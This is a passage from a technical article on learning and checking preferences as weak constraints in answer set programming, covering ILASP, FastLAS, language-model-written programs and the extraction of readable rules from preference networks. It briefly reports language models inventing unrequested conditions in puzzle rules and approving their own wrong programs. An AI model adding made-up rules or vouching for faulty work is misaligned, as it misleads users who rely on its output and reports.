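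For the robot, a missing fact can license an action. Someone puts a new vase on the table and nobody adds `fragile(vase)`. The program cannot derive that working fast would break it, so the fast plan has penalties of (0, 2) and wins. The designer could turn the default around:

```
fragile(X) :- on_table(X), not sturdy(X).
```

Now the robot treats the vase as fragile unless someone states otherwise. It also treats a spoon as fragile if nobody has listed it as sturdy, and spends seven extra minutes protecting it. Under the old rule, a missing fact could lead to a broken vase instead. The designer has to decide which mistake is worse, and that decision is also a preference, although the weak constraints don't include it.

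Answer set programming also has a second kind of negation, written with a minus sign, which requires positive grounds for believing that something is false:

```
:- fast, on_table(X), not -fragile(X).
```

This line forbids the fast plan unless the program can derive that each object on the table is not fragile. It is safer, but somebody has to supply facts or rules from which the program can derive that each spoon is not fragile. None of these versions protects an object that the robot's sensors missed, because without `on_table(vase)` no rule applies to the vase.

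Dropping the assumption that something is false until proved also causes errors. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026) compared answer set programs with programs for SMT solvers, which use ordinary logic and have no built-in way to make that assumption. Five language models wrote both kinds of program for 200 problems involving defaults and exceptions. When the task was to determine what holds in every possible answer set, the answer set programs were right 92.9% of the time and the SMT programs 35.8%, barely above chance. The SMT programs answered "unknown" to 94.5% of the problems, though that was correct for only about a third. A robot that reasoned this way would rarely break a vase, but it would also rarely complete a task such as clearing a table.

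### Writing it down and keeping it current

Ishay and Lee write that listing commonsense knowledge is "tedious and prone to omissions". Higuera Ruiz and colleagues note that a program for a serious task may need hundreds of rules, and that handwritten rules do not carry over to domains with a different vocabulary. They report that a program with 64 handwritten rules answered every test question about computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. A program with 57 handwritten rules answered only 77.5% of the questions about real photographs, which contain many more kinds of object and relation.

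Borys and Stepanova warn that with too much background knowledge, their learning system may not find any rules in a reasonable time. They also had to tune the limits on the rules by hand.

Facts also go out of date. When Ben moves out and someone deletes `resident(ben)`, the box of glasses he left behind is no longer protected under the narrow definition of `owned`. Someone updating a list of residents has no reason to think about glasses. Adding a line can also cancel old conclusions, so a maintainer cannot judge an edit by reading the edited line alone and has to rerun the program on outcomes whose ranking is already known.

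### When the concepts change

Background knowledge can be correct but use terms that no longer fit the agent's model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to entities in its model of the world, or ontology, and what happens when the agent adopts a better model. An agent trained in classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined through the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so the goal has no definite meaning.

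De Blanc's proposal is to translate the new states into old ones and keep the old values. If $U_0$ gives the value of each old state, the value of a new state $s$ is

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_0(s')$$

where $\phi(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that $s$ corresponds to the old state $s'$. A search looks for this translation and one in the opposite direction together, so that each model predicts as accurately as possible what the other predicts about the results of actions and about what the agent will see.

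One test used an agent that believed its corridor had four squares and wanted to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovered that there were five squares. The best translation from ten runs matched the old ends to the new ends and split the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third squares. The right-hand end kept its value of 1 and every other square got 0, as one would hope.

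The translation preserves other goals less accurately. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, it would give the new second square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. An all-or-nothing goal would then include partial credit that nobody chose. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, becomes impractical for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

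A logic program can fail with less warning than De Blanc's agent, which has to settle what its goal means before it can plan. Suppose the robot gets new vision software that reports `mug` and `tumbler` where the old software reported `cup`, while the program still contains only `fragile(cup)`. Under the closed-world assumption, the program now treats nothing on the table as fragile, and the robot keeps planning, but without any penalties for breakage. The solver clingo prints a notice when a rule uses a predicate that nothing in the program could make true, but no notice appears here because `fragile(cup)` is still in the file.

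People can at least repair faulty background knowledge by hand. The rule `fragile(mug).` translates a single word, as de Blanc's translation does for a whole model, and anyone can check the rule. Other changes require a decision. If the household starts renting its crockery, for example, somebody has to decide whether a rented cup counts as owned.

### Language models as authors

Language models can now do much of the writing. Szeider tested an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 128 problems in ordinary English, including timetables, puzzles and planning tasks. The agent wrote, ran and revised programs, and solved every problem in every run. The best earlier result on a different benchmark was 58.5%, although that benchmark also counted correct programs as failures if their wording differed from the reference answer.

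Higuera Ruiz and colleagues gave each of nine models an empty file, a solver and one hour to write all the rules for answering questions about pictures or short videos. On photographs, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 92.8% and 98.8%, well above the handwritten rules' score. Across all the tests, these three models' programs failed on 2.5% to 4.2% of questions, and GPT-5's failed on 27.6%. About half of GPT-5's failures were questions its program didn't answer. The failures of Sonnet, Opus and DeepSeek were mostly wrong answers, which are harder to notice than missing ones. Opus wrote 343 rules for the photographs, against 57 in the handwritten program, so a person checking its work has six times as many rules to read.

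Smaller models that people can run themselves do worse. In *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (Schrader, Lange and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.3 70B solved 31% of a set of logic puzzles when given two examples. Training it on programs that a solver had checked, and adding a search guided by the solver, raised this to 67%.

Solver feedback corrects some kinds of error far better than others. In Ishay and Lee's 2026 experiments, a model writes a program, sees the solver's output, and either revises the program or approves it. Average accuracy rose from 54.6% without revision to 78.0% with it. They counted the faulty final programs that four reasoning models wrote for grid puzzles and unusual Sudokus:

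| Fault | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 360 | 18 |
| Runs out of time | 17 | 9 |
| Has no answer set | 116 | 104 |
| Gives a wrong answer | 117 | 127 |

Revision removed nearly all the programs that would not run, but it did not reduce the excess of programs that ran but were wrong. The models' own approval was an unreliable check. Of the outputs each model approved, 5% were wrong for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37% for DeepSeek V3. The reasoning models left out 46 constraints with no reference guide, 32 with a short one and 66 with a long one, so more documentation did not necessarily help.

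The earlier *LLM+AL* experiments illustrate such faults. Ishay and Lee had a model describe 30 puzzles in an action language, a notation for actions and their effects that a computer translates into answer set programs. After revision, 25 faults remained in the rules. Twelve were missing rules, eight misstated something in the puzzle, and five were rules that imposed invented conditions. For example, in one river-crossing puzzle where only one missionary and one cannibal can row, the model added a rule that the two may never share the boat. Revision cut missing declarations from 18 to 7 but missing rules only from 16 to 12, and the number of invented rules stayed at five.

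Some errors trigger no warning. *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization* (2026) reports that models writing Datalog, a simpler relative of answer set programming, sometimes swap a predicate's arguments. The program still passes all syntax and type checks but returns no results. If a model wrote `belongs_to(gus, cup)` instead of `belongs_to(cup, gus)` for the robot, the cup would have no owner, and breaking it would carry no penalty under either definition of `owned`.

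Legal and social rules, which are closer to preferences than puzzles are, have produced worse results in small trials. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model translated four such statements into code. The researchers accepted three of the translations as correct and discovered the error in each only while writing the paper. One measured the distance to a satellite along the ground, ignoring its altitude. The fourth translation worked, but the model had built a definition into the rule itself, as if the robot's designer had put "belongs to a resident" directly into the weak constraint. That makes the definition easier to see, but every other rule about ownership then needs its own copy, and the copies can become inconsistent. *Know Your Limits* (2026), which translates legal text for an SMT solver, also finds that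 translation can introduce false assumptions.

Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments, and errors on fully stated puzzles will probably keep falling. In the example of the guest's cup, however, "Don't break anything that belongs to the household" fits both definitions of `owned`, so even a better model can only guess which one the designer meant, or ask.

Test cases can reveal errors in the background knowledge. In *LLM+AL*, the language model writes small queries with their expected results, for example that an overloaded boat cannot cross, and the solver runs them. A model that has misunderstood the household's rules may repeat the mistake in its tests, so a person should supply at least some of the expected results. Comparing a plan that takes two minutes but breaks a guest's cup with one that takes nine minutes and breaks nothing would be enough to expose the robot's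 narrow definition.

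## How can the rules be learned from comparisons?

A learning system can also learn preferences from the comparisons that expose faulty definitions. Someone picks the better of two plans, and the system searches for weak constraints that rank the plans the same way. Law and colleagues published the first method for this in 2015 and called it Learning from Ordered Answer Sets.

A learner cannot learn weak constraints from the usual positive and negative examples in ILP. These examples specify what should or should not be an answer set, but weak constraints do not change which answer sets exist, so a learner that looks for the shortest program to fit the examples will leave out every weak constraint. Some earlier systems learned ratings such as "good" and "poor" instead, but a robot that rates forty plans as good cannot use those ratings to choose among them.

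### Brave and cautious comparisons

Besides background knowledge, the learner receives a hypothesis space, which is the finite set of rules it may use to build a program. Whoever sets up the task defines this space by specifying the predicates that conditions may use, the permitted weights and the number of priority levels.

The learner also receives partial descriptions of outcomes. Each description is a pair $e = \langle e^{inc}, e^{exc} \rangle$, where $e^{inc}$ is the set of atoms that must hold and $e^{exc}$ is the set of atoms that must not. An answer set $A$ fits the description if $e^{inc} \subseteq A$ and $e^{exc} \cap A = \emptyset$. Atoms in neither set may be true or false, so many answer sets can fit one description.

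An ordering example $\langle e_1, e_2 \rangle$ places one description above another. It can make a weak claim or a strong one:

- A program respects the example *bravely* if at least one answer set that fits $e_1$ dominates at least one that fits $e_2$.
- A program respects it *cautiously* if every answer set that fits $e_1$ dominates every one that fits $e_2$.

Take the small timetable with two slots on Monday and two on Tuesday. An academic would rather have both Monday slots and a free Tuesday than interviews in the first slot of each day. Only one timetable fits the first description. Four fit the second, because it leaves the later slot on each day open. The three brackets that count slots in different ways now give three different results:

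| Bracket | What the penalty counts | Bravely respected? | Cautiously respected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[1@1]` | whether any slot is taken | no | no |
| `[1@1, D]` | days with a taken slot | yes | yes |
| `[1@1, D, S]` | taken slots | yes | no |

Counting slots fails the cautious test because the Monday timetable and the two-day timetable with the fewest interviews tie at two each. It passes the brave test because some two-day timetables have three or four interviews.

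If each description fits exactly one outcome, as with two finished plans, brave and cautious orderings mean the same thing. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) uses brave orderings to record both users' and neural networks' choices between pairs of items.

### Learning an academic's timetable

In the main example of Law and colleagues, interviews can take place in three slots a day from Monday to Wednesday. Monday's first slot and Wednesday's second are for applicants to course c1, and the other seven are for course c2. The learner may use `assign`, `type` and `neq` (which means "is different from") in its conditions, weights of 1 and −1, and two priority levels. It gets three comparisons:

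1. Cautious: a timetable that uses nothing except Monday 1, Tuesday 2 and Wednesday 3 is better than any that uses both Monday 1 and Monday 2.
2. Cautious: a timetable that leaves Monday 1, Tuesday 2, Wednesday 1 and Wednesday 2 free is better than any that fills Tuesday.
3. Brave: a timetable that includes Monday 2 and 3, all of Tuesday, and Wednesday 1 and 3 is better than one with exactly Monday 1, Wednesday 1 and Wednesday 3.

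From these the system learns two weak constraints:

```
:~ assign(D,S), type(D,S,c1). [1@2,D,S]
:~ assign(D,S1), assign(D,S2), neq(S1,S2). [1@1,D,S1,S2]
```

In English, the academic wants as few c1 interviews as possible and, among timetables with the same number of c1 interviews, as few interviews as possible on the same day.

The brave comparison determines which concern comes first. The timetable with seven interviews has none for c1 and a same-day penalty of 10, so its penalties are (0, 10), with level 2 listed first. The timetable with three interviews has penalties of (1, 2). If both constraints were at one level, the penalties would add up to 10 and 3, so the timetable with three interviews would be preferred and the comparison would fail. The comparison could not be cautious, because the description of the longer timetable leaves Monday 1 open. Adding that interview makes the penalties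 (1, 14), which is worse than (1, 2).

Other programs of the same length fit equally well. One replaces `type(D,S,c1)` with `not type(D,S,c2)`, which makes no difference while there are only two courses, so no comparison between the existing timetables can distinguish the two programs. If the department adds a third course, the original program ignores its interviews, while the alternative avoids them.

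### How the search works

Trying every program one by one would take far too long, so the learning algorithm, ILASP2, discards them in groups:

1. Find the shortest program, measured by its number of conditions, that fits the positive examples and brave orderings and that no recorded counterexample rules out.
2. Look for a counterexample: an answer set that matches a negative example, or a pair of answer sets that violates a cautious ordering.
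3. If there is one, record it. This rules out every program that produces the same unwanted answer set or fails to rank the same pair correctly. Return to step 1.
4. If there is none, stop and return the program.

On the interview task, the shortest program that fits the brave comparison rewards every interview, since this ranks seven interviews above three. It violates the first cautious comparison, and the solver might show this by comparing Monday 1 alone with Monday 1 and 2 together. Recording that pair rules out this program and every other program that does not rank Monday 1 alone higher. For example, a program that penalises only c1 interviews ties the two timetables, so the search never has to examine it separately.

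An ordinary answer set solver carries out steps 1 and 2 together. For a program with $n$ conditions, a solution has a penalty of $2n$ if it contains a counterexample and $2n + 1$ if it doesn't. The solver minimises the penalty, so it returns a counterexample whenever the program has one. If the returned solution has an odd penalty, no counterexamples are left.

The original ILASP ruled out failing programs one at a time. To learn the rules of sudoku from 283 candidate rules, it went through 332,437 failing programs and took 486.2 seconds. ILASP2 needed nine counterexamples and 0.69 seconds for the same task.

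### What the guarantees cover

Law and colleagues prove that ILASP2 is sound and complete, which means that if it stops, it returns exactly the shortest programs that fit all the examples. It always stops if the background knowledge and candidate rules expand into finitely many rules without variables. The guarantee covers only the examples, so the person might still disagree with the program about a new pair of outcomes.

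Deciding whether some program fits the examples is NP^NP-complete, even for tasks without variables. Roughly, after guessing a program, a solver must show that no answer set violates a negative example or a cautious ordering, and that check is as hard as an NP problem. Learning without preferences is in the same complexity class, so adding comparisons does not raise the worst-case complexity class.

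No program can fit cautious comparisons that form a cycle. If a person places A above B, B above C and C above A, a program would have to give some outcome a lower penalty than itself. Brave comparisons can form a cycle without contradiction. For example, the learned timetable program places one version of the seven-interview description above the three-interview timetable and another version below it. Even without a cycle, there may be no solution if the hypothesis space lacks a rule needed to express the preferences.

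### How many comparisons does it take?

To test the method, Law and colleagues used the three-day timetable, which has 512 possible versions, and a hypothesis space of 184 weak constraints. They drew 100 target programs at random from that space, each with one to three constraints, and generated 20 sets of comparisons for each target. They measured how often the learned program ranked a pair of timetables the same way as the target. Average accuracy reached 90% with around 10 comparisons. At that accuracy, the learned program still ranks about 13,000 of the 130,816 possible pairs differently from the target.

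The comparisons specified between five and nine of the nine slots. In a second test, descriptions helped only if they specified more than half of the slots, and helped most at about 90%. A description that specifies fewer slots covers more pairs, which makes a cautious comparison more informative. But the target is less likely to rank all those pairs the same way, so fewer comparisons are cautious.

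These results show that the search can recover a preference that the learner can express. Every target came from the learner's hypothesis space, and every comparison was correct. The experimenters also knew the target, so they could mark a comparison as cautious whenever it held for all pairs. A real academic would have to think through every way of completing both descriptions before giving that label.

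### Wrong and inconsistent answers

People change their minds and contradict themselves. Under the 2015 definition, two opposite cautious comparisons are enough to leave a task without a solution. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, therefore attach a penalty to each example and minimise

$$|H| + \sum_{e\,\in\,\mathrm{uncov}(H)} \mathrm{penalty}(e)$$

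where $|H|$ is the number of conditions in the program $H$, and $\mathrm{uncov}(H)$ contains the examples that it fails to satisfy. An infinite penalty marks an example that the program must satisfy.

Suppose 100 people compare the robot's fast and careful plans, 60 choose the careful one, and each answer a program fails to reproduce adds a penalty of 1. A program that penalises broken objects scores 1 + 40 = 41, one that penalises minutes scores 61, and an empty program scores 100. The learner returns the rule against breakage. It would return the same rule if 95 people had chosen the careful plan, and the rule doesn't show how many disagreed. The score also doesn't distinguish a minority's sincere preference from an answer given by mistake. If the vote were split evenly, the two opposite programs would tie at 51, and the learner could return either.

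The learned program can also omit rare concerns. If only one comparison in 200 depends on a scratched heirloom, the constraint `:~ scratched(X), heirloom(X). [1@2,X]` adds 2 to the score and avoids a penalty of only 1, so the best program leaves it out. Law and colleagues faced this problem when they used ILASP3, a later version of the system, to learn rules for detecting when people in a video were meeting. The group of people meeting changed in only 22 of 24,530 examples. They gave those 22 a penalty of 100, because with equal penalties the system would probably have returned an empty program. For the robot, someone would similarly have to decide in advance to give larger penalties to comparisons involving injuries or heirlooms.

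Random errors do less damage. In one test, the system learned simulated travellers' preferences about journeys from up to 200 comparisons, half of which stated that two journeys were equally good. With 20% of the comparisons wrong, average accuracy still exceeded 90%, and learning from 200 comparisons took about a minute. With 40% wrong, accuracy was just under 80%. In a separate test on learning relations between numbers, most of the labels were wrong, and ILASP3 learned the relation they supported, "greater than or equal to", instead of "less than". A consistent bias, such as always choosing the first option shown, would be harder to average out than the random errors in the journey test.

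### Tests on real preferences

The same paper also used two sets of real choices. In one, 60 people each compared every pair of ten cars, 45 pairs in all, described by body type, transmission, engine capacity and fuel. In the other, 60 people each ranked ten kinds of sushi with seven recorded attributes. ILASP3 learned a separate program for each person from about 90% of the pairs and predicted the rest. Qomariyah and Kazakov had earlier tested three other methods on the same data:

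| Method | Accuracy on cars | Accuracy on sushi |
|---|---|---|
| ILASP3 | 0.880 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.832 | 0.76 |
| Decision tree | 0.747 | 0.81 |
| Aleph, an older ILP system | 0.729 | 0.78 |

Law and colleagues point out that this test is too easy, because if the training pairs show that a person prefers A to B and B to C, it follows that they prefer A to C, even if that pair was held out. They therefore ran a harder test on the cars that held out every comparison involving one car, and accuracy fell slightly, to 0.863. They did not run the other methods on the harder test or repeat it for sushi.

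For the first car buyer, one run produced this program:

```
:~ fuel(2). [1@4]
:~ body(1), transmission(2). [-1@3]
:~ engine_cap(V0). [V0@2, V0]
:~ body(1). [-1@1]
```

Once the codes are translated, the four lines summarising about 40 choices show that the buyer prefers, in order of priority, hybrids, automatic sedans, smaller engines, and sedans over SUVs. Readers still have to take the order into account. The last line matters only between a manual sedan and an SUV with the same fuel type and engine size, because the higher levels settle every other case.

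Some car buyers gave answers that formed cycles, so no program could match all of their answers. The sushi rankings contained no cycles, but Law and colleagues allowed for errors there too, because people may care about something that the seven attributes leave out. An unexplained choice may therefore come from a mistake or from a missing predicate. The learner's score does not distinguish between the two, so finding out which it was requires looking at the unexplained choices one by one.

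### Later versions of ILASP

*Iterative Learning of Answer Set Programs from Context Dependent Examples* (2016) introduced ILASP2i, a version of ILASP that lets each example include its own facts, such as the details of one journey. ILASP2i learns a program from a small set of examples, adds an example that the program gets wrong, and repeats, so it avoids working with all the examples at once. It reached at least 85% accuracy from around 40 examples.

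This works less well when answers may be wrong. A single example then adds only its own small penalty, and the learner has to collect many similar ones before a new rule is worth its length. ILASP3 and ILASP4, which Law (2021) describes in *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming*, translate a failed example into a condition on the program itself. Suppose a comparison puts outcome $A_1$ above $A_2$. For each candidate rule $R$, let $\Delta_l(R)$ be the penalty that the rule gives $A_1$ at level $l$ minus the penalty it gives $A_2$. If the background knowledge contains no weak constraints, a program $H$ ranks the pair correctly exactly when some level $l$ satisfies

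$$\sum_{R \in H} \Delta_l(R) < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{R \in H} \Delta_k(R) = 0 \ \text{ for every } k > l$$

When the robot's careful plan is compared with its fast one, the rule against breakage contributes 0 − 1 = −1 at level 2, and the rule against minutes contributes 9 − 2 = 7 at level 1. Together the two rules rank the pair correctly, because level 2 takes priority and its sum is negative. The rule against minutes alone ranks the pair incorrectly. The learner can test any combination of rules by adding up these numbers at each level, without computing answer sets again.

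When the learner derives a condition from one example, it can check which other examples a program must fail if the program breaks that condition, and add their penalties together. ILASP3 computes conditions that a program meets if and only if it satisfies the example, and these can become very long. ILASP4 uses shorter conditions that are necessary but may not be sufficient, so it may have to return to the same example.

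Law timed these versions on timetables of different sizes, with 200 error-free comparisons and 180 candidate rules:

| Days | Possible timetables | ILASP2i | ILASP3 | ILASP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 10.1 s | 17.0 s | 4.3 s |
| 4 | 4,096 | 29.0 s | 36.2 s | 5.2 s |
| 5 | 32,768 | 53.8 s | 22.6 s | 6.8 s |

The number of timetables grows 64-fold from the top of the table to the bottom, while ILASP4's running time less than doubles. The size of the hypothesis space limits ILASP more than the number of timetables does, because all these versions start by listing every candidate rule. Each extra predicate or variable multiplies the number of candidates, so a household robot with hundreds of predicates would need someone to narrow the list first.

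### What FastLAS can learn

*FastLAS* (Law, Russo and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that builds a small set of candidate rules from the examples instead of listing every possible rule. The set still contains a best solution, and the system can handle tens of thousands of examples. Users can also choose how programs are ranked, whereas ILASP always uses length plus penalties.

FastLAS cannot learn weak constraints. D'Asaro (2026) tested version 2.2.0 in *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* and reports that it accepts no ordering examples and learns neither choice rules nor recursive rules. To apply FastLAS to sushi preferences, D'Asaro replaces comparisons with a list of what one person likes and dislikes. FastLAS learns from six items that the person likes seafood with an oiliness of at least 3. This rule has the same problem as ratings, since it does not rank two oily kinds of seafood.

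FastLAS could still learn the definitions that a preference uses, such as which objects count as owned. One of its modes can learn a predicate that never appears in the examples, as long as the background knowledge connects it to something that does. D'Asaro uses this mode to learn which of an agent's moves are valid from records that show only whether a violation occurred.

Another of his tests shows that penalties can make learned rules much more readable. FastLAS learned an access policy from about 450 requests that an organisation's rules had granted or refused. When it had to fit every request, it produced about 55 rules, some of which were overfitted to a single user. With a penalty of 1 for each request it failed to fit, it produced about nine. The shorter policy also did better on new requests. Its F1 score, which accounts for both wrongly granted and wrongly refused requests and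 has a maximum of 1, was 0.974, compared with 0.929 for the longer policy.

### Compared with a fitted reward model

A numerical reward model learns from the same kind of data. If 60 of 100 people choose the careful plan, the Bradley-Terry formula scores it higher than the alternative by $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41. If 95 do, the gap is about 2.94. The learned weak constraint is the same in both cases, so the reward model keeps information about disagreement that the logic program loses.

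The logic program can be learned from few comparisons mostly because someone chose its vocabulary beforehand, which narrowed the possibilities. About a million programs contain up to three of the 184 timetable rules. Each answer to a well-chosen either-or question can at best halve the number of candidates, so 20 answers could in principle single out one program. A reward model built on a large language model has thousands of weights in its last layer alone, and training has to determine from the data what matters. But a Bradley-Terry model whose only inputs were broken cups and minutes would not need many comparisons either, and the support vector machine's 0.832 on the car data suggests that numerical methods can also learn from about 40 answers when there are few attributes.

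The two approaches also fill gaps in the data differently. Suppose someone prefers taking nine minutes and breaking nothing to taking two minutes and breaking a cup, and prefers six minutes to nine when nothing breaks. A reward model that adds up cups and minutes fits both answers if it penalizes a broken cup more than seven extra minutes. The answers do not determine the exact penalty, which will depend on details of the training.

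If ILASP is given the same two answers and can use only `broken` and `minutes`, with weights of 1, −1 or the number of minutes, the shortest program that fits puts breakage at level 2 and minutes at level 1. The robot would then spend a whole day to save a cup, although nobody was asked about anything longer than nine minutes. If the person later said that a day was too long, somebody would have to add a candidate rule with a larger weight, such as 100 per cup, to the hypothesis space so that ILASP could fit the new answer.

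## Can a readable program be extracted from a trained network?

ILASP can learn from a network's rankings the same way it learns from a person's. A researcher queries the trained network on pairs of items, records which item it ranks higher, and gives these rankings to ILASP as brave orderings. ILASP returns a few weak constraints that imitate the network's rankings. The researcher doesn't need the network's weights or training data, so the method would suit someone who has to check a network that another company built.

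The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases in which the program $T$ gives the same answer as the network $f$. On $K$ test pairs it is

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[\,T(x_k) = f(x_k)\,]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A program that copies a network's mistakes has high fidelity, and one that corrects them loses some.

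A program can imitate the network globally or locally. A global program should match the network on pairs from the whole range of items. A local program has to match it only on slight variations of one pair, to explain why the network ranked, say, the carbonara above the risotto.

In 2020, researchers used ILASP in both ways on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that draws a boundary between classes. *White-box Induction From SVM Models* (2020) describes a different system for these classifiers, which chooses the conditions of its rules using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to one prediction. In *Using Inductive Logic Programming to globally approximate Neural Networks for preference learning* (2022), Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues moved on to neural networks, which predicted people's choices better than support vector machines did (82.7%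 against 76.5%). They concede that their programs did not approximate the networks very well. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a larger version of the experiment.

### One network per person

The data come from a survey in which 54 people each ranked 21 Italian recipes, drawn from 100 popular ones on the website GialloZafferano. Each person sorted three overlapping lists of ten, and an algorithm combined the lists. If somebody placed A above B in one list and B above C in another, the algorithm put A above C. Of the 210 pairs of recipes per person, an average of 17% were labelled "uncertain" because the lists contradicted each other or did not connect the two recipes. The label therefore doesn't mean that the person liked both recipes equally.

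The researchers trained a small network for each person on 157 pairs and tested it on the other 53. Average accuracy was 82.7%. They then extracted programs only for the ten people whose networks were most accurate, so the results below may be better than they would be for a typical person.

A typical learned program has five weak constraints, one at each priority level. This one has the highest priority:

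```
:~ value(dairies, V1), category(3). [V1@5, V1]
```

One line of the program penalises the amount of dairy in a first course (category 3, usually pasta, rice or soup). The other four favour, in descending order of priority, less stewing, more difficult recipes, more meat and more vegetables. Taken literally, the program ranks a main course covered in cheese above a pasta dish with a sprinkling of it, because the line about dairy applies only to first courses. The order of the priority levels is also easy to get wrong. A worked example in the paper itself compares level 1 before level 2, the reverse of the standard order.

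The networks' inputs distinguished 36 classes of ingredient, such as pork and chicken, but ILASP used only 12 broader groups, such as meat, to save time. If a network ranks chicken above pork, a program written with these groups cannot express that ranking.

### How closely did the programs match?

With all of ILASP's features in use and at most five weak constraints per program, the global programs scored as follows on 105 test pairs:

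| Training pairs | Fidelity | Precision | Recall | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 66.6% | 37.7% | 42.6% | 72 s |
| 105 | 71.6% | 41.4% | 42.1% | 6,102 s |
| 190 | 65.0% | 35.8% | 35.5% | 22,211 s |

More data did not reliably help, and learning time rose from about a minute to more than six hours. The 190 pairs happened to be less similar to the networks' own training data than the 105 pairs were. A network may answer unfamiliar pairs less consistently, which leaves less of a pattern to imitate.

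Precision and recall are much lower than fidelity. Recall is how often the program gives a particular answer, such as "the first recipe", when the network does, and precision is how often the network gives that answer when the program does. The answer "uncertain" causes particular trouble. Fossemò and colleagues explain that a program gives it only when two recipes have equal penalties at every level, which seldom happens when the penalties depend on amounts of ingredients.

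If the reported figures are plain averages over the three possible answers, as seems likely, they are worse than they look. A program that gave the same answer to every pair would have an average recall of 33%, and the programs in the bottom row reached 35.5%. In that case, the networks' answers must also have been lopsided, because a fidelity of 65% would have required a recall of at least 43% if no answer had made up more than half of the test pairs. A program that always gave the network's most common answer might therefore have come close to 65% fidelity too, but the study reports no such baseline.

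### Fewer features

To save time, the researchers tried principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated features with a smaller number of weighted mixtures called components. They used it in two ways. One was to keep only the 15 original features with the largest weights in the first eight components. The other was to give ILASP the components themselves. With 105 training pairs, the results were:

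| What ILASP could use | Fidelity | Weak constraints | Time | Agreement with the person's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all features | 71.6% | 5.0 | 6,102 s | 57.9% |
| 15 selected features | 73.7% | 4.9 | 971 s | 61.0% |
| 10 components | 72.4% | 1.6 | 13 s | 57.2% |

The last column uses ratings from 1 to 10 that people gave to ingredients and cooking methods. The researchers replaced the direction and priority of each learned line with those implied by the ratings, then counted how often the two versions ranked a pair the same way.

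Learning from components is almost 500 times as fast, but it makes the program much less readable. A typical result is `:~ value(pc0,V1). [V1@1,V1]`, which penalises the first component, a mixture of every ingredient, cooking method and cost in the data. To read it, somebody has to translate the component back into its most heavily weighted features, which leaves out the rest. Selecting features keeps the original features in the program and still saves most of the time. Its two-point gain in fidelity is too small to mean much with only ten people.

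### Explaining one answer at a time

For the local programs, the researchers took 100 pairs per person, made many slightly altered copies of each by adding random noise to the recipes' features, and had the network label the copies. ILASP learned from these and then had to reproduce the network's answer on the original pair. With 105 copies and the selected features, the amount of noise made a large difference:

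| Noise (standard deviation) | Fidelity | Precision | Recall | Weak constraints | Time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 42.7% | 36.6% | 2.57 | 960 s |
| 0.1 | 86.1% | 66.0% | 67.0% | 1.43 | 192 s |
| 0.01 | 96.8% | 66.8% | 66.1% | 1.06 | 4.5 s |
| 0.001 | 98.1% | 68.3% | 68.4% | 1.00 | 3.9 s |

The task is nearly trivial by the time fidelity reaches 98%. The noise is then so low that over 90% of the copies can have the same label, and one line is enough to reproduce it. The line "less dairy is better" gives the right answer for any pair in which the higher-ranked recipe contains less dairy, whether or not dairy affected the network's answer. Agreement with the person's own ratings fell from 64% at a noise level of 0.1 to 58% at 0.001.

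The scores also leave out the 5–10% of pairs for which ILASP returned an empty program, mostly because the network had answered "uncertain" to nearly all the copies. The researchers thought it was unclear how to test an empty program, though it ranks everything equally, which is how the other programs represent "uncertain".

### Learning from the person instead

The researchers also gave ILASP the people's own answers directly, without using the networks. With the selected features, the programs predicted 77.5% of the held-out pairs correctly, with a precision of 49.0% and a recall of 50.9%. Learning took about 43 hours (155,306 seconds) per person. With 20 components, learning took under a minute and accuracy was 72.4%.

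The programs therefore came within about five points of the networks' 82.7%, although the true gap is probably wider, since the ten people were those whose networks did best. Both figures may overstate the methods' accuracy, because some held-out pairs follow from the training pairs, as in the easier of the two tests on car buyers. Somebody who wants a readable model of a person's taste gains little by training a network first and then imitating it, because the errors can add up. If a program matches a network on 70% of pairs and the network matches the person on 83%, the program may match the person on as few as 53%. Extraction makes sense when the network will make the decisions and somebody needs to know how it ranks the options.

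### What does a fidelity of 70% tell a reader?

Ranking 100 recipes involves 4,950 pairs, and a program with 70% fidelity mispredicts the network's choice on roughly 1,485 of them, without the reader knowing which. Two programs with 70% fidelity can disagree on 60% of pairs if they make their mistakes on different ones. One might put dairy first and the other not mention dairy at all. A fidelity of 70% therefore gives little support to the claim that any single line of the program describes the network's preferences.

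High fidelity is even weaker evidence that a concern missing from the program is also missing from the network. These programs were limited to five lines, and ILASP tends to omit rare concerns, as in the scratched heirloom example. If one comparison in 200 depends on whether somebody gets hurt, a program that never mentions injury can still have a fidelity of 99.5%. Fidelity also depends on which pairs the researcher samples, and random pairs will include few of the rare cases that matter most.

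The extracted program is more useful as a list of guesses to check. If it has a rule against dairy in first courses, somebody can change only the amount of cheese in a pasta recipe and see which version the network ranks higher. Repeating this for a hundred recipes takes little time and tests the rule directly, however closely the whole program matches the network. The altered recipes have to stay realistic, because the network's rankings of strange ones may not reflect its behavior in ordinary use.

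### Rules from an agent's behaviour

An agent trained by reinforcement learning often has a policy but no network that compares outcomes. The examples used to learn a program from it therefore pair each situation with the action the agent took, and the learned rules describe when it takes each action. The resulting program contains no weak constraints and provides no ranking.

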